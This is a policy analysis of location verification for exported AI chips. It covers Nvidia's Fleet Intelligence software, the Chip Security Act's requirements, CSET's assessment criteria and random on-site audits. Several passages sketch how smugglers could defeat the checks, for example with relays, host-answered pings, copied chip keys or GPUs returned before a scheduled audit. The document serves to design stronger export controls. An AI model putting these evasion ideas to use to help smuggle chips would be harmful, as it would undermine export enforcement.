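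Since version 1.5, users have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature assures an auditor that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not verify the contents. If the operator supplied the location, the signed report only repeats the operator's claim.

Switching the software off does not help an operator pass the check, as long as someone notices the missing reports. A neocloud that has to run Fleet Intelligence would need to explain why its GPUs had stopped reporting, whereas a voluntary user would not. But Nvidia can notice that a GPU never enrolled only if it has a separate list of the GPUs that each neocloud bought. Its announcement does not mention comparing enrolled GPUs against such a list.

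The agent could still run on hardware that the operator can access. Nvidia could keep most of the existing software if it added landmarks at known positions and had the GPU sign each timed challenge.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Congress is considering whether to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

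The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers are considering for the Senate's version of the defense bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the prospects for chip legislation in general, but the article does not name the bills.

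The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, such as a resale in Japan. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this passage and argues that the deadline is too slow. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that a planned bill from Representative Bill Foster would give the department six months to write its rules.

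A mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals as options. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and Rehman reads the bill as accepting any one. An attestation here appears to mean a company's statement about its chips, not a cryptographic proof, so an owner willing to lie would not need a relay.

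The Chip Security Act's main requirement does not mention relays, set a tolerance or specify where a chip must keep its key. The Commerce Department could perhaps infer such rules from the word "reliable", because a ping that the host can answer by itself is not reliable evidence of a chip's location. But the same passage requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so a manufacturer could argue that stronger checks were not yet practical.

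That wording would probably rule out anything like 5G CATS, because nobody has built a chip with the necessary radio. Its effect on timed signatures is less clear, since the published accounts of the H100 prototype do not establish whether the GPU itself produced the timed replies. The department could resolve this by requiring that only the chip can produce the timed reply, that the host never has access to the key, and that the manufacturer publish the tolerance. It could also require a test with a relay before approving a system.

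### CSET's four criteria

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses ways of checking a chip's location by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria.

Fleet Intelligence is hard to place in one of these categories. Nvidia's guides mostly describe features of inventory software, which CSET rated lower than ping-based checks. But the use of delay that Nvidia described to Reuters would make it a ping-based check. Until Nvidia explains which delay it measures and who responds to the ping, users can't assume that it deserves the higher rating.

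Accuracy and security are also separate questions. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best. To bound the distance to 20 miles at fibre speed, a landmark would need a reply within about 0.32 ms, including any time the GPU spent signing. Alpay and Alpay's fastest reply from a rented B200's server gave a radius of about 49 miles. Even a result accurate to 20 miles would locate only the machine that answered, which might be a server with a copied key.

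### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

Supporters of the bill argue that the tools are ready. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology "already exists". But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

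However, Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America's summary, he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

Foster's account is plausible, given that Nvidia has since announced that it will require location software for some customers. But the bill allows several mechanisms, and implementing one of them would not necessarily stop a relay. The evidence supports the association's use of "untested" better than its use of "infeasible". Timed challenges have existed since the 1990s, and Nvidia already collects data from 100,000 GPUs, but nobody appears to have published a test with a relay in front of a real AI accelerator.

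The best argument for an imperfect location check is that smugglers would have to spend more to beat it, and failed checks would give investigators leads. Export controls can be useful without stopping every chip, and even a weak warning within a day would reach investigators far sooner than shipping records do now.

The check raises a smuggler's costs more if the GPU itself has to answer the challenge. If the GPU must sign every timed reply, a smuggler in Shanghai needs a permitted site much closer to China, an unusually fast link or a copy of each chip's key. If the host can answer, an ordinary server in Tokyo is enough. A check that the host can answer would still catch careless smugglers and create a record of false statements, but it would add little to the cost of a planned operation.

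Auditors may also trust a pass too much. If a regulator inspected only sites whose chips failed the timing check, it would visit an honest data centre with a congested connection but never a smuggler whose proxy answers in time. A regulator should therefore choose some inspections because of slow replies and others at random from the sites that pass.

An inspector visiting a site can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a site has 1,000 registered GPUs and 100 of them are abroad, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Checking 44 raises the chance to 99%. The inspector still has to confirm the identity of each GPU in the sample with the network disconnected.

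The committee's version of the bill refers to "periodic" on-site audits, and Rehman objects that this does not require random or short-notice visits. An operator who knew the date of an audit could bring the missing GPUs back for the day. Pings would help because the operator would also need to keep up the deception between audits.

Nvidia says it will keep checking after shipment that its products are still at customers' sites, so Fleet Intelligence will not be its only safeguard. The cost-benefit analysis on CSET's export controls page recommends combining site visits with pings. This makes sense because pings can cover many sites cheaply and often, while an inspector can discover that a GPU is missing even when another machine has been answering its pings with a valid key.
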